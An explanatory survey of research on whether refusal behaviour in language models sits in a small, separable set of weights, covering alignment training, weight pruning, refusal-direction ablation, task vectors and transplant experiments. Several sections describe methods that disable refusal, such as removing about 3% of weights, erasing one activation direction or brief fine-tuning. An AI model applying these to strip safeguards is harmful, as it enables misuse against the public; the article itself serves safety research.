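# Whether safety behavior is localized in a separable subspace of language model weights

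## How refusal is trained into a model's weights

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picking one and repeating. Developers who release these models as chat assistants train them further, partly to teach them to refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons or other harm. A model stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that define the network. Since about 2023, researchers have asked whether refusal occupies a part of the weights that can be separated from the rest. The answer matters to anyone who adapts a released model to a new job, merges two models, or wants to know how easily someone could remove the refusals. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, and most of it concerns refusal rather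 than safety more broadly.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. For each token in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model computes it. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a stored list of numbers for that token. In each layer, the attention component adds information gathered from this token and the ones before it, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds something it computes from this token's stream alone. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into probabilities for the next token. Because every component adds to the same list, matrices in layers 5 and 25 can push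 the stream in the same direction or cancel each other out.

The attention and MLP components consist mostly of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers called weights. The weights stay fixed after training, whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each prompt, including the contents of the residual stream. If a weight of 3 multiplies an input of 2 for one prompt and 7 for another, the resulting activations are 6 and 21. Some experiments on refusal change weights and others change activations, and a finding about one does not necessarily hold for the other.

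### From base model to aligned model

Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can plausibly continue a document but has not learned a fixed role as an assistant. Developers turn it into an aligned model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to make the answers in example conversations more probable. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. In preference training, they adjust the weights to favor a chosen answer over a rejected answer to the same prompt. The most common method for open models is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from these pairs of answers.

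The pairs used to train refusal can come from the model itself. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, has the model answer each harmful prompt three times. If the answers include both a refusal and an unsafe completion, the refusal becomes the chosen answer and the unsafe completion becomes the rejected one.

OLMo 3, a model family whose developers publish the checkpoints from each stage, makes it possible to see when refusal arrives. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and had another model judge the answers. The base model gave harmful help 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut that to 3.0%. Preference training then raised the rate, and a last stage of reinforcement learning brought it down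 again, to 3.9%. In this family, at least, supervised fine-tuning did nearly all the work. (The base model's other 61% need not be refusals, since a rambling answer also counts as giving no harmful help.)

The alignment update is the difference between the aligned model's weights and the base model's. It includes more than refusal because the training data cover many other skills. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the OLMo 3 recipe with 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. One collection of ordinary chats supplies 302,406 of the fine-tuning examples, logic puzzles 159,882, and one set of mathematics problems 149,958. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957. The preference data train the model's style as well. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, they include multi-turn conversations and adjustments to answer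 length that encourage concise replies.

The model also learns the format of a conversation at this stage. Chat models receive prompts wrapped in special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, produces gibberish when given a prompt in this format. So the alignment update includes the ability to read the chat format, habits of tone and length, instruction following, some mathematics, and refusal.

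Refusal also depends on a model's general language ability. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for five steps to commit fraud. To decline it properly, a model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognize that fraud is illegal, and compose a suitable reply. The first and third of these are general language abilities.

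*Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe, found instead that removing the safety data from its supervised fine-tuning mix changed the safety score but left most other skills about the same. The paper describes the safety data as "generally orthogonal" to the rest. This is good evidence that other skills do not need the safety examples, but it doesn't show much about which weights those examples change, because two skills can share weights even when neither skill's test score depends on the other's training data.

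### Updates, subspaces and task vectors

Researchers looking for a safety region in a model's weights use terms from linear algebra. A weight update is the model's weights after some training minus its weights before. If two weights go from (2, 5) to (2.1, 4.7), the update is (0.1, −0.3). A task vector is the same difference treated as an object that researchers can scale, add to another model's weights or subtract from them. Half of this task vector is (0.05, −0.15).

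Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, applied the idea to an entire alignment update. They subtracted the weights of Llama 2, Meta's base model, from those of its chat version, and added the difference, the "chat vector", to a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained further on Traditional Chinese text. Without more training, the resulting model followed instructions and declined inappropriate requests in Chinese. Its average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts was 0.07, against 0.16 without the vector. The vector transferred the other effects of chat training along with refusal, and with another Chinese model, adding only half of it lowered the score for instruction following from 7.07 out of 10 to 4.61. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) uses the same subtraction to transfer reasoning ability.

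Weight arithmetic needs models with a common ancestor. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that one can reorder a network's hidden units without changing what it computes. Two networks trained from scratch will therefore store similar functions in different places, and adding their weights mixes those that serve unrelated functions. Models that start from the same pretrained weights mostly keep the same units in the same roles.

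The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first. If the 4 were a 5, the rank would be 2. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by strength. For example, a matrix that stretches everything threefold east to west and shrinks it to a tenth north to south splits into pieces of strength 3 and 0.1. Dropping the weak piece changes the matrix little, so researchers use SVD to find the few directions that account for most of an update.

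A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. In a room, "east" and "north" together span the floor. Projection splits a vector into the part inside a subspace and the part outside it, and keeps one. For example, the arrow (3, 4, 5) splits into (3, 4, 0) along the floor and (0, 0, 5) straight up. If the columns of a matrix U have length one and are perpendicular to each other, then UUᵀv is the part of v inside the subspace they span, and v − UUᵀv is the part outside.

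The same formula applies to a whole weight matrix. Wei and colleagues feed a layer a set of example answers, collect the outputs, and use SVD to find the r directions in which those outputs vary most, which form the columns of U. Replacing the weight matrix W with UUᵀW keeps only the part of the layer's output that lies in those directions. If the examples are refusals, the directions kept are the ones that matter most for producing refusals, though many of them may matter just as much for producing any sentence.

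LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank update to them, built as the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-16 update to it has only 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% as many.

### Recognizing harm, refusing it and staying harmless

"Safe" can mean three things in these experiments. Harm recognition is the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Refusal is declining a harmful request. Harmlessness is a property of the output, regardless of how the model produced it. A model can recognize a request as harmful and still comply. It can also answer a request for a fraud plan with a warning about fraud, which is harmless but not a refusal.

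The easiest way to count refusals is to search for set phrases. Arditi and colleagues score an answer as a refusal if it contains a string such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Wei and colleagues measure attack success rate as the share of 100 harmful instructions for which the answer lacks the usual refusal phrases. A phrase search doesn't check the rest of the answer, so garbled text counts as a successful attack. Arditi and colleagues therefore add a second score from a judge model, Llama Guard 2, which classifies each answer as safe or unsafe.

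Neither score shows whether a model refuses too much. Researchers test for this with benign prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, a common benchmark, has 250 of these and 200 unsafe prompts. The share of the 250 that a model declines measures over-refusal.

The measures can disagree badly. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models and used one judge to score compliance and another to score harmfulness. Compliance scores were generally higher, because models often gave answers that were neither refusals nor harmful. For the smallest model, with one billion parameters, the two scores often moved in opposite directions during training. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, one model replied even to harmful requests with a single letter. A judge marked many of these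 replies as unsafe, although the model had lost the ability to write a sentence, not its safety.

A model's answer may not show whether it recognized a request as harmful, so harm recognition needs a different kind of test. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing format markers, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. The researchers also appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, but shifting them along the refusal direction generally did not. *HARC* (2026)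 finds a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B, widest in the late layers, and reports the same structure in five model families.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal

The search for a safety region began with the finding that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one pass over Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate how harmful each answer was from 1 to 5. The share with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5, even though nothing in the data was meant to undo refusal. Training on just ten examples chosen to undo refusal raised the shares to 50.0% and 88.8%.

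Newer models show the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for only 25 updates (five passes in batches of 20). Attack success rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attack success rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while MMLU fell less, from 74.3% to 69.7%. These settings were harsher than the officially recommended ones used for Llama by Qi and colleagues, who had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally do more damage.

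How much refusal a model loses depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. When LoRA replaced full fine-tuning, the attack success rate on Llama was 2.4% after training on the same 100 examples and 44.8% after training on 5,000. Harmless fine-tuning can severely weaken refusal, but it does not always do so. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses of refusal from LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, also using LoRA on GSM8K, found that the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

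When refusal collapses, models still seem to recognize harm. In the fine-tuned Llama model, Guo and colleagues still found a refusal signal that grew from layer to layer, but a compliance signal had overtaken it. Ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to zero. In a version with extra safety training, starting the answer with an apology cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that take speech as input, which still detect harm but no longer refuse.

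If a few dozen small updates can remove refusal and leave most other abilities intact, refusal may sit in a small part of the model. Alternatively, refusing and complying may be so closely matched in an aligned model that a slight shift spread across all the weights could make it comply. Fragility alone does not show which explanation is right. Two studies from 2024 seemed to support the first. Wei and colleagues disabled refusal in Llama 2 chat models by removing about 3% of the weights, and Arditi and colleagues did so in 13 chat models by erasing a single direction from the activations.

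## What it would mean for safety to be localized and separable

Researchers often sum up findings like those of Wei, Arditi and their colleagues by calling safety "localized". The word can refer to at least six different claims about a region, which can be any set of weights, neurons, layers or directions.

| Property | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Concentration | Changing a small region is enough to alter refusal. |
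| Selectivity | That change leaves utility (performance on ordinary tasks) nearly intact. |
| Stability | Different datasets and search methods lead to the same region. |
| Distinctness | Training on unrelated tasks does not move the weights along it. |
| Protectability | Guarding the region during later training guards refusal. |
| Composability | Developers can add the region to a merged model, or keep it there, without losing refusal or the other model's skills. |

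A region is separable if it is concentrated, selective, stable and distinct. Protectability and composability concern what developers can do with it.

### Why no property guarantees the next

Concentration is the easiest property to show, but it needs a fair comparison. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, compared two ways of suppressing refusal in Google's Gemma-2-9B. One uses a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, to pick out features in the activations, and removes selected features at a single layer. The other shifts the activations along one refusal direction at every layer. For the same total change to the activations, removing features produced more harmful answers, so it seemed more precise. But when the researchers applied the refusal direction at only that same layer, it produced more harmful answers than removing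 features at every size of change, by up to 29 percentage points. They counted only answers that were both unsafe and coherent.

Weights that matter for safety can be concentrated in a small region and still matter for other abilities. When Wei and colleagues zeroed the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama-2-7B-chat, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Removing only the top safety direction out of 4,096 lowered accuracy to 0.38. A model this badly damaged may fail to refuse because it can no longer write a proper sentence. The researchers found a region of about 3% of the weights that could be removed with utility mostly intact, but only after excluding weights that also scored high for utility.

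A selective region need not be stable. A model might contain many small sets of weights, where removing any one of them would disable refusal without affecting mathematical ability. Each set would be concentrated and selective, but researchers would find different sets when they used different datasets.

Training on other tasks may change even a stable region. Selectivity depends on which weights the model uses now, while distinctness depends on which weights later training will change. For example, a model may be able to do algebra without a region, but more algebra training may still change that region, because training adjusts any weight that helps reduce the error.

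A model with three weights shows how safety can be localized without being separable. Suppose safety training changes the weights by (3, 1, 0). The squared length of this update is 9 + 1 + 0 = 10, and 90% of it lies on the first axis, so safety is concentrated there. Fine-tuning the model on a task then changes the weights by (4, 0, 3). This update has a squared length of 25, of which 16, or 64%, also lies on the first axis. Removing that axis from the task update protects the safety weight but discards most of the update, leaving only (0, 0, 3).

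If the task update is (0, 0, 5) instead, its squared length is again 25, but none of it lies on the first axis, so removing that axis leaves the task update unchanged. Safety is equally concentrated in both cases but distinct only in the second. Establishing distinctness therefore requires comparing the safety update with a task update, and a region may be distinct from one task but not from another.

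Squared length is only a rough guide to behavior. Removing 64% of it doesn't necessarily remove 64% of the skill, because some directions affect the output more than others. Squared length also doesn't reflect sign. The update (−4, 0, 3) has the same 64% of its squared length on the first axis as (4, 0, 3), but it changes the safety weight in the opposite direction.

A distinct safety subspace also doesn't guarantee that safety can be protected. Suppose the three-weight model refuses harmful requests whenever its first weight is larger than its third. After safety training these weights are 3 and 0, so it refuses. The task update (0, 0, 5) then raises the third weight to 5, and the model complies. Freezing the first weight would not have prevented this, because the update never changed it. Something similar may have happened in the Llama model of Guo and colleagues, where a compliance signal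 became stronger than the refusal signal. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had ranked as most important for safety, fine-tuning still broke refusal. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old mechanism.

Finally, a protectable region may not survive a merge. Suppose now that the model refuses whenever its first weight is above 2, whatever the others are. Preventing changes to the first weight during training then always preserves refusal. But a developer who averages the safety update (3, 1, 0) with the task update (0, 0, 5) gets (1.5, 0.5, 2.5). The merged model complies because averaging halved the safety update, even though the two updates didn't conflict.

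### A formal condition for composability

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, give composability a precise form, which they call weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ for input x, and let θ₀ be the weights before fine-tuning. Add a safety vector s and a mathematics vector m, scaled by α and β. The model is disentangled if

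- f(x; θ₀ + αs + βm) = f(x; θ₀ + αs) when x is a harmful request,
- f(x; θ₀ + αs + βm) = f(x; θ₀ + βm) when x is a mathematics problem,
- f(x; θ₀ + αs + βm) = f(x; θ₀) when x is neither.

Under this definition, each vector changes the model's answers only on its own inputs. The definition assumes that the two sets of inputs don't overlap. That assumption fits refusal poorly, because a chemistry question can be both an ordinary task and a possible hazard.

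The researchers tested the idea on CLIP, a family of models that link images and text. They added the task vectors for eight image-classification tasks to a single model, which kept on average 76.5% of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy when they used the smallest CLIP model and 88.8% when they used the largest. Interference was low when they scaled the vectors down and grew when they scaled them beyond their original size. Composability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how much of each vector is added.

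Two vectors can interfere even if they are perpendicular, as Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. For small updates, the change in a model's output is approximately the update multiplied by the gradient, which is the list of how much the output changes with each weight. So a mathematics vector leaves refusal unchanged if it is perpendicular to the gradient of the model's output on harmful requests, whether or not it is perpendicular to the safety vector.

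In the three-weight model whose refusal score is the first weight minus the third, the gradient of the score is (1, 0, −1). The safety update (3, 1, 0) raises the score by 3. The task update (0, 0, 5) lowers it by 5, even though it is perpendicular to the safety update. Liu and colleagues treat perpendicular weights as a sign that a model uses different internal features for different tasks, and they think these separate features cause clean merging. They also found that vectors merged better after training with a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update toward being perpendicular to one another.

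Composability does not require concentration. The chat vector of Huang and colleagues carried refusal across although it was an entire alignment update.

### Published criteria

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) name three criteria for a safety region. Reliability means that changing or constraining the region changes how the model responds to safety-related questions. This combines concentration with part of protectability, since the constraints they list include freezing the region during harmful fine-tuning. Locality means that such changes leave other abilities alone, which is selectivity. Convergent identifiability means that datasets covering different kinds of harm all lead to the same region, which is stability. They note that earlier work had checked reliability and locality to some extent but not convergence. Their own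 tests of four search methods found at best moderate overlap between the regions identified.

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a safety subspace. First, updates that affect safety, whether from alignment or harmful fine-tuning, should lie mostly inside it. Second, updates from unrelated tasks should barely overlap with it, and projecting those updates onto the subspace should not change the model's safety. Li and colleagues' criteria don't include this second condition, distinctness. Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace in their experiments that met both conditions.

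The condition on safety-related updates requires harmful fine-tuning to undo refusal in the same directions in which alignment created it. If fine-tuning can bypass refusal, as in the three-weight model, its update may lie mostly outside the subspace even though alignment wrote refusal into a small region. Low overlap between the alignment and harmful fine-tuning updates is therefore better evidence against protectability than against concentration.

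Neither set of criteria includes composability. A region could pass every test in both papers and still fail in a merge.

### Measuring overlap

Researchers use three measures to test stability and distinctness. A raw score on any of them means little without its chance level, the value expected from regions picked at random.

The share of an update's squared length that remains after projection onto a subspace measures how much of the update lies inside it. Ponkshe and colleagues call this share the energy-kept ratio. For an update Δ and the projection UUᵀ onto the subspace, it is ‖UUᵀΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖², where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In the worked example, it is 64%. A random subspace of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions keeps k/d of the squared length on average, which is 33% for one dimension out of three and 2.4% for 100 out of 4,096.

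Subspace overlap compares two subspaces by computing ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k₁, k₂), where the columns of Q and R form orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, and k₁ and k₂ are their dimensions. The overlap is 0 if every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger.

The expected overlap between two random subspaces is the larger of k₁ and k₂ divided by d. QᵀR has k₁ × k₂ entries, one for each pair of directions, and the square of each entry averages 1/d, so the expected sum of squares is k₁k₂/d. The formula divides that sum by the smaller of k₁ and k₂, which leaves the larger one over d. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 100/4,096, or about 0.024. If one of them has 1,000 dimensions, the chance level rises to about 0.24, however small the other is. An overlap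 of 0.2 would be about eight times chance in the first case and below chance in the second.

Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, compares sets of individual weights or neurons. It is the number of members the sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two sets of equal size with an IoU of 0.5 share two-thirds of their members. Two random sets that each contain a fraction p of all the weights have an expected IoU of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.026 when p is 5% and 0.11 when p is 20%.

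The IoU figures that Li and colleagues report are the number of weights in all ten sets divided by the number in at least one. The chance level for ten small sets is practically zero, but the measure is also stricter than a pairwise IoU. A ten-way IoU can never exceed the lowest IoU between any two of the sets, so one unusual dataset can make it much lower.

Greater overlap than chance would produce is only weak evidence that safety has its own region of the weights. Two updates may overlap because both improve the model's handling of English, for example, and using two safety datasets may identify the same weights because the model needs those weights for every answer. Comparison with an unrelated task is a stronger test. If safety has its own region, two safety updates should overlap more with each other than either does with an update from training on mathematics.

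### Locating a behavior and controlling it

Overlap measures compare regions that researchers have already picked out. To link a region to refusal, researchers usually remove it and see what happens. If a model stops refusing after they zero some weights, it needed those weights to refuse, but the weights don't necessarily contain the refusal behavior. Refusal also depends on general language abilities, and damage to any of them can end it. Zeroing weights that only pass information from one layer to the next could therefore stop refusals as clearly as zeroing weights that determine whether the model refuses. If a removal has no effect, the weights may still be involved in refusal, because other weights may compensate for their loss. Li and colleagues suggest such compensation as one reason why a fixed safety region may be hard to find.

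Work on factual knowledge offers a precedent. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in changing it. The paper uses causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt and then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. In one example, adding noise to "The Space Needle" cut the probability that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, would answer "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Tracing locates the fact in the layers whose restoration brings back most of the probability.

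The researchers then edited 652 facts, one layer at a time, to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the standard choice for the editing method, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing located there. Success was close to its maximum at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, but it also means an edit could work at almost any layer. Tracing was hardly more useful when the goal was to erase a fact or strengthen it.

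Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. In their view, tracing shows which activations carry a fact as the model runs, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Success with one method therefore does not confirm what the other would show.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a broader behavior, truthfulness. Earlier work had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (separate units within the attention components) as where it represents truth. Pushing these heads' activations in a fixed direction made answers more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads usually did not. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones.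 They also tried 24 randomly chosen single heads and found five where an edit worked as well as fine-tuning across all heads.

They say the refusal studies of Wei and Arditi rely on this kind of evidence. The objection is weaker for these studies, since zeroing weights or erasing a direction gives researchers much less freedom than training a new edit. Still, researchers need to compare a successful removal with removals of other regions of the same size before treating it as evidence that the region is special.

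In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ruled out the possibility that these experiments failed only because the methods identified the wrong weights. They trained two models on facts about invented authors, restricting the updates for some of those facts to a random 10% of the "value vectors", the rows of an MLP matrix that researchers believe store facts. Then they tried to make the models forget those facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Across four forgetting methods, changing the original vectors gave no significantly better balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping the rest.

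The true location may still matter for whether a change lasts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained invented personal details into known weights and tested three existing forgetting methods. The best one suppressed the details well but hardly favored the right weights. A randomly chosen weight from the true location scored higher than one from elsewhere 51.5% of the time, when chance is 50%. For a fourth method, which was given the true location and could change only those weights, the figure was 91.5%. After further training on other people's details, fewer of the forgotten email addresses came back with this method than with the others, but for phone and driver's license numbers, the best existing method did equally well. The fourth method also used a different training objective, so location may not explain its whole advantage.

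*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers a possible reason why location could matter. If an edit only blocks the stage where a model reads out a fact, the fact may remain in the activations, where someone could extract it another way. An edit to the earlier lookup stage should be harder to get around. If the same holds for refusal, two edits with the same attack success rate could differ in how easily later training reverses them. But Lee, Boglioni and their colleagues knew the right location only because they had confined the knowledge there during training. Ordinary safety training doesn't confine refusal this way, so there may be no comparable location to find.

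## Whether a small set of weights carries refusal

The best-known evidence that refusal is concentrated in a small set of weights comes from pruning methods, which shrink a network by deleting the weights that matter least to its performance. Wei and colleagues used these methods to look for weights that matter for refusal and little else.

### Scoring weights on refusals and on ordinary answers

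They gave every weight in Llama-2-7B-chat two scores. The safety score comes from harmful instructions paired with the model's own refusals. The utility score comes from everyday instructions and answers, from which they had filtered out anything about safety. Each score estimates how much worse the model would become at producing those answers if the weight were zero. "Worse" means a higher loss L, a number that rises as the model gives the listed answer a lower probability. For a weight w and one example, the score is

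|w × ∂L/∂w|,

the size of the weight times the rate at which the loss changes with it. The researchers average this over all the examples. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01. Because the estimate takes each weight alone, it can miss backups. If two weights do the same job and either would be enough, both can score near zero, although removing the pair would end the behavior.

Wei and colleagues took the weights with the highest safety scores and removed any that also ranked high for utility, to leave out weights that the model needs for any answer. They used projection to do the equivalent for directions. If Πˢ projects onto the main directions of a layer's output during refusals, and Πᵘ onto those during ordinary answers, then (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW is the part of the weight matrix W that contributes to refusals and lies outside the utility directions.

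Removing the weights left on the list, less than 3% of the total, raised attack success from near 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests was 0.58 before the removal and stayed above 0.5 afterward. Results were similar for the 13-billion-parameter version of the model. Both models date from 2023, and Wei and colleagues chose them partly because few other open models had received such extensive safety training.

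The other half of their result suggests the opposite. Without the set difference, removing the top-scoring safety weights left accuracy at about 0.35. Guessing would average roughly 0.375, since three of the six tests offer two possible answers and three offer about four. The model needs the weights that matter most for refusal to give any answer at all. The set difference discards those, so the 3% region contains only weights that matter for refusal and that the model doesn't need for ordinary answers.

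Accuracy "above 0.5" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would erase about two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing. The evidence from directions is clearer. In one case, changing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions raised attack success to 71% on ordinary harmful prompts and left accuracy at 0.58. So refusal depends partly on directions that can be changed without lowering accuracy, at least as measured by six multiple-choice tests.

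In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) applied the same kind of attribution to the same 7-billion-parameter model. With 2.95% of the weights removed, the attack success rate was 91%, and accuracy on a different set of benchmarks fell from 52.2% to 47.1%. Of the single components they tested, the matrices that write the MLPs' output to the residual stream showed the strongest effect. They left the comparison with random sets of weights to future work, so their study confirms the earlier result but still lacks the control that result most needed.

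Wei and colleagues also measured how much the highest-scoring safety weights and utility weights overlap in each layer. They overlapped less in MLP layers than in attention layers, and so did the main directions for safety and utility. The researchers conclude that the two behaviors are more separate in MLP layers. Less overlap indicates greater selectivity, but it doesn't show which component contributes more to refusal.

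### Copying weights from an aligned model into its base

Removal shows what a model needs in order to refuse. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested the converse by copying groups of weights from an aligned model into a matching model without that safety training and counting the resulting refusals.

The researchers used two pairs of models. In the Qwen pair, the recipient was a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the donor was the same model after training on about 15,000 safety examples, so the difference between their weights comes mostly from safety training. In the Llama pair, the recipient was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the donor had gone through both Meta's chat training and safety training, so the difference includes everything that turns a base model into an assistant. For each of three benchmarks, the researchers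 kept 30 harmful prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered. They read every answer themselves.

The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 after each transplant. The researchers count layers from zero.

| Pair and benchmark | All attention weights | All MLP weights | MLP weights in layers 8–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 3 |
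| Qwen, AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 10 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 17 | 1 |

In every row, the MLP weights carried over at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. Only the Qwen pair was tested on a larger set of 100 harmful prompts, where the MLP weights carried over 61 refusals and the attention weights carried over 8.

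The MLP matrices are larger, though, with about four times as many weights as the attention matrices in Llama-3.1-8B and about seven times as many in the Qwen model. The last column allows a fairer comparison, because four layers of MLP weights in the Qwen model contain almost exactly as many weights as all its attention matrices together. The best four-layer block, layers 8 to 11, carried 7, 3 and 10 refusals, compared with 5, 2 and 10 for attention. On the 100 prompts, that block carried 13 refusals and attention carried 8, but four of the other six blocks did worse than attention. The MLPs hold most of the refusal that can be transplanted largely because they hold most of the weights, and the experiment does not show that they carry more refusal per weight than attention does.

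Layers 8 to 11 stand out more for consistency than for strength. Zong and colleagues also built up each model one block at a time, always choosing the block that added the most refusals. This procedure picked layers 8 to 11 first in all six combinations of model pair and benchmark. But on SGXSTest in the Qwen pair, four other blocks each carried just as many refusals alone, and the researchers broke ties by counting other safe answers. In the Llama pair, the winning block never carried more than 2 refusals out of 30. With 100 prompts, it carried 13, only slightly more than the 11 carried by the runner-up, layers 20 to 23.

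The blocks also interact strongly. In the Llama pair, transplanting the eight blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals in total on TwinPrompt, while transplanting them together produced 21. On AdvBench, the totals were 1 and 17. Most refusals in that pair therefore required more than one block. In five of the six build-ups, adding a block reduced the number of refusals at some point. The Qwen model refused 24 of 30 TwinPrompt requests with six blocks and 19 with all seven. Differences of a few prompts out of 30 could be noise, and the drop was much smaller on the larger set, from 64 to 61 out of 100.

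Attention and MLP weights also depend on each other. In the Llama pair, the donor refuses all 30 SGXSTest prompts by construction. Transferring only its MLP weights to the other model produced 4 refusals, and transferring only its attention weights produced none. The other 26 refusals must require both kinds of weight together, or the few weights that are neither.

The MLP weights that transfer much of the donor's refusal behavior also transfer many of its mistaken refusals. The researchers collected 100 harmless prompts that the Qwen donor wrongly refuses. Transplanting the full MLP carried over 33 of those refusals, compared with 2 for attention and 1 for layers 8 to 11 alone. The experiments covered only two pairs of models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is too early to say whether layers 8 to 11 are as important to refusal in other models.

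### Neurons, attention heads and circuits

Other researchers look for units with a recognizable function. They usually use "neuron" to mean one row or column of an MLP matrix and the activation it produces. A circuit is a set of neurons, attention heads or both that together produce a behavior.

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched for refusal circuits in base models, before any safety training. The three models studied, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, already refused between 15.6% and 48.0% of one set of harmful requests. The researchers attached an on-off switch to every MLP neuron and trained the switches while keeping the weights fixed. The training had three goals: the neurons left on should produce refusals, the other neurons, used alone, should produce compliance, and as few neurons as possible should stay on.

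The circuits contain less than 1% of the parameters. With only these neurons active in the MLPs, all three models refused every harmful request, and with only the other neurons active they refused none. On a second benchmark, removing the circuit raised attack success in the Llama model from 48.4% to 91.2%, with similar rises in the other two. Removing the same number of random neurons, a control needed to support a claim of concentration, had much less effect.

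The evidence that the circuit is sufficient for refusal is weaker than the evidence that it is necessary. The switches covered only MLP neurons, so all the attention weights remained active. The test of the isolated circuit also used harmful requests, on which a network that apologized in response to every request would score 100%.

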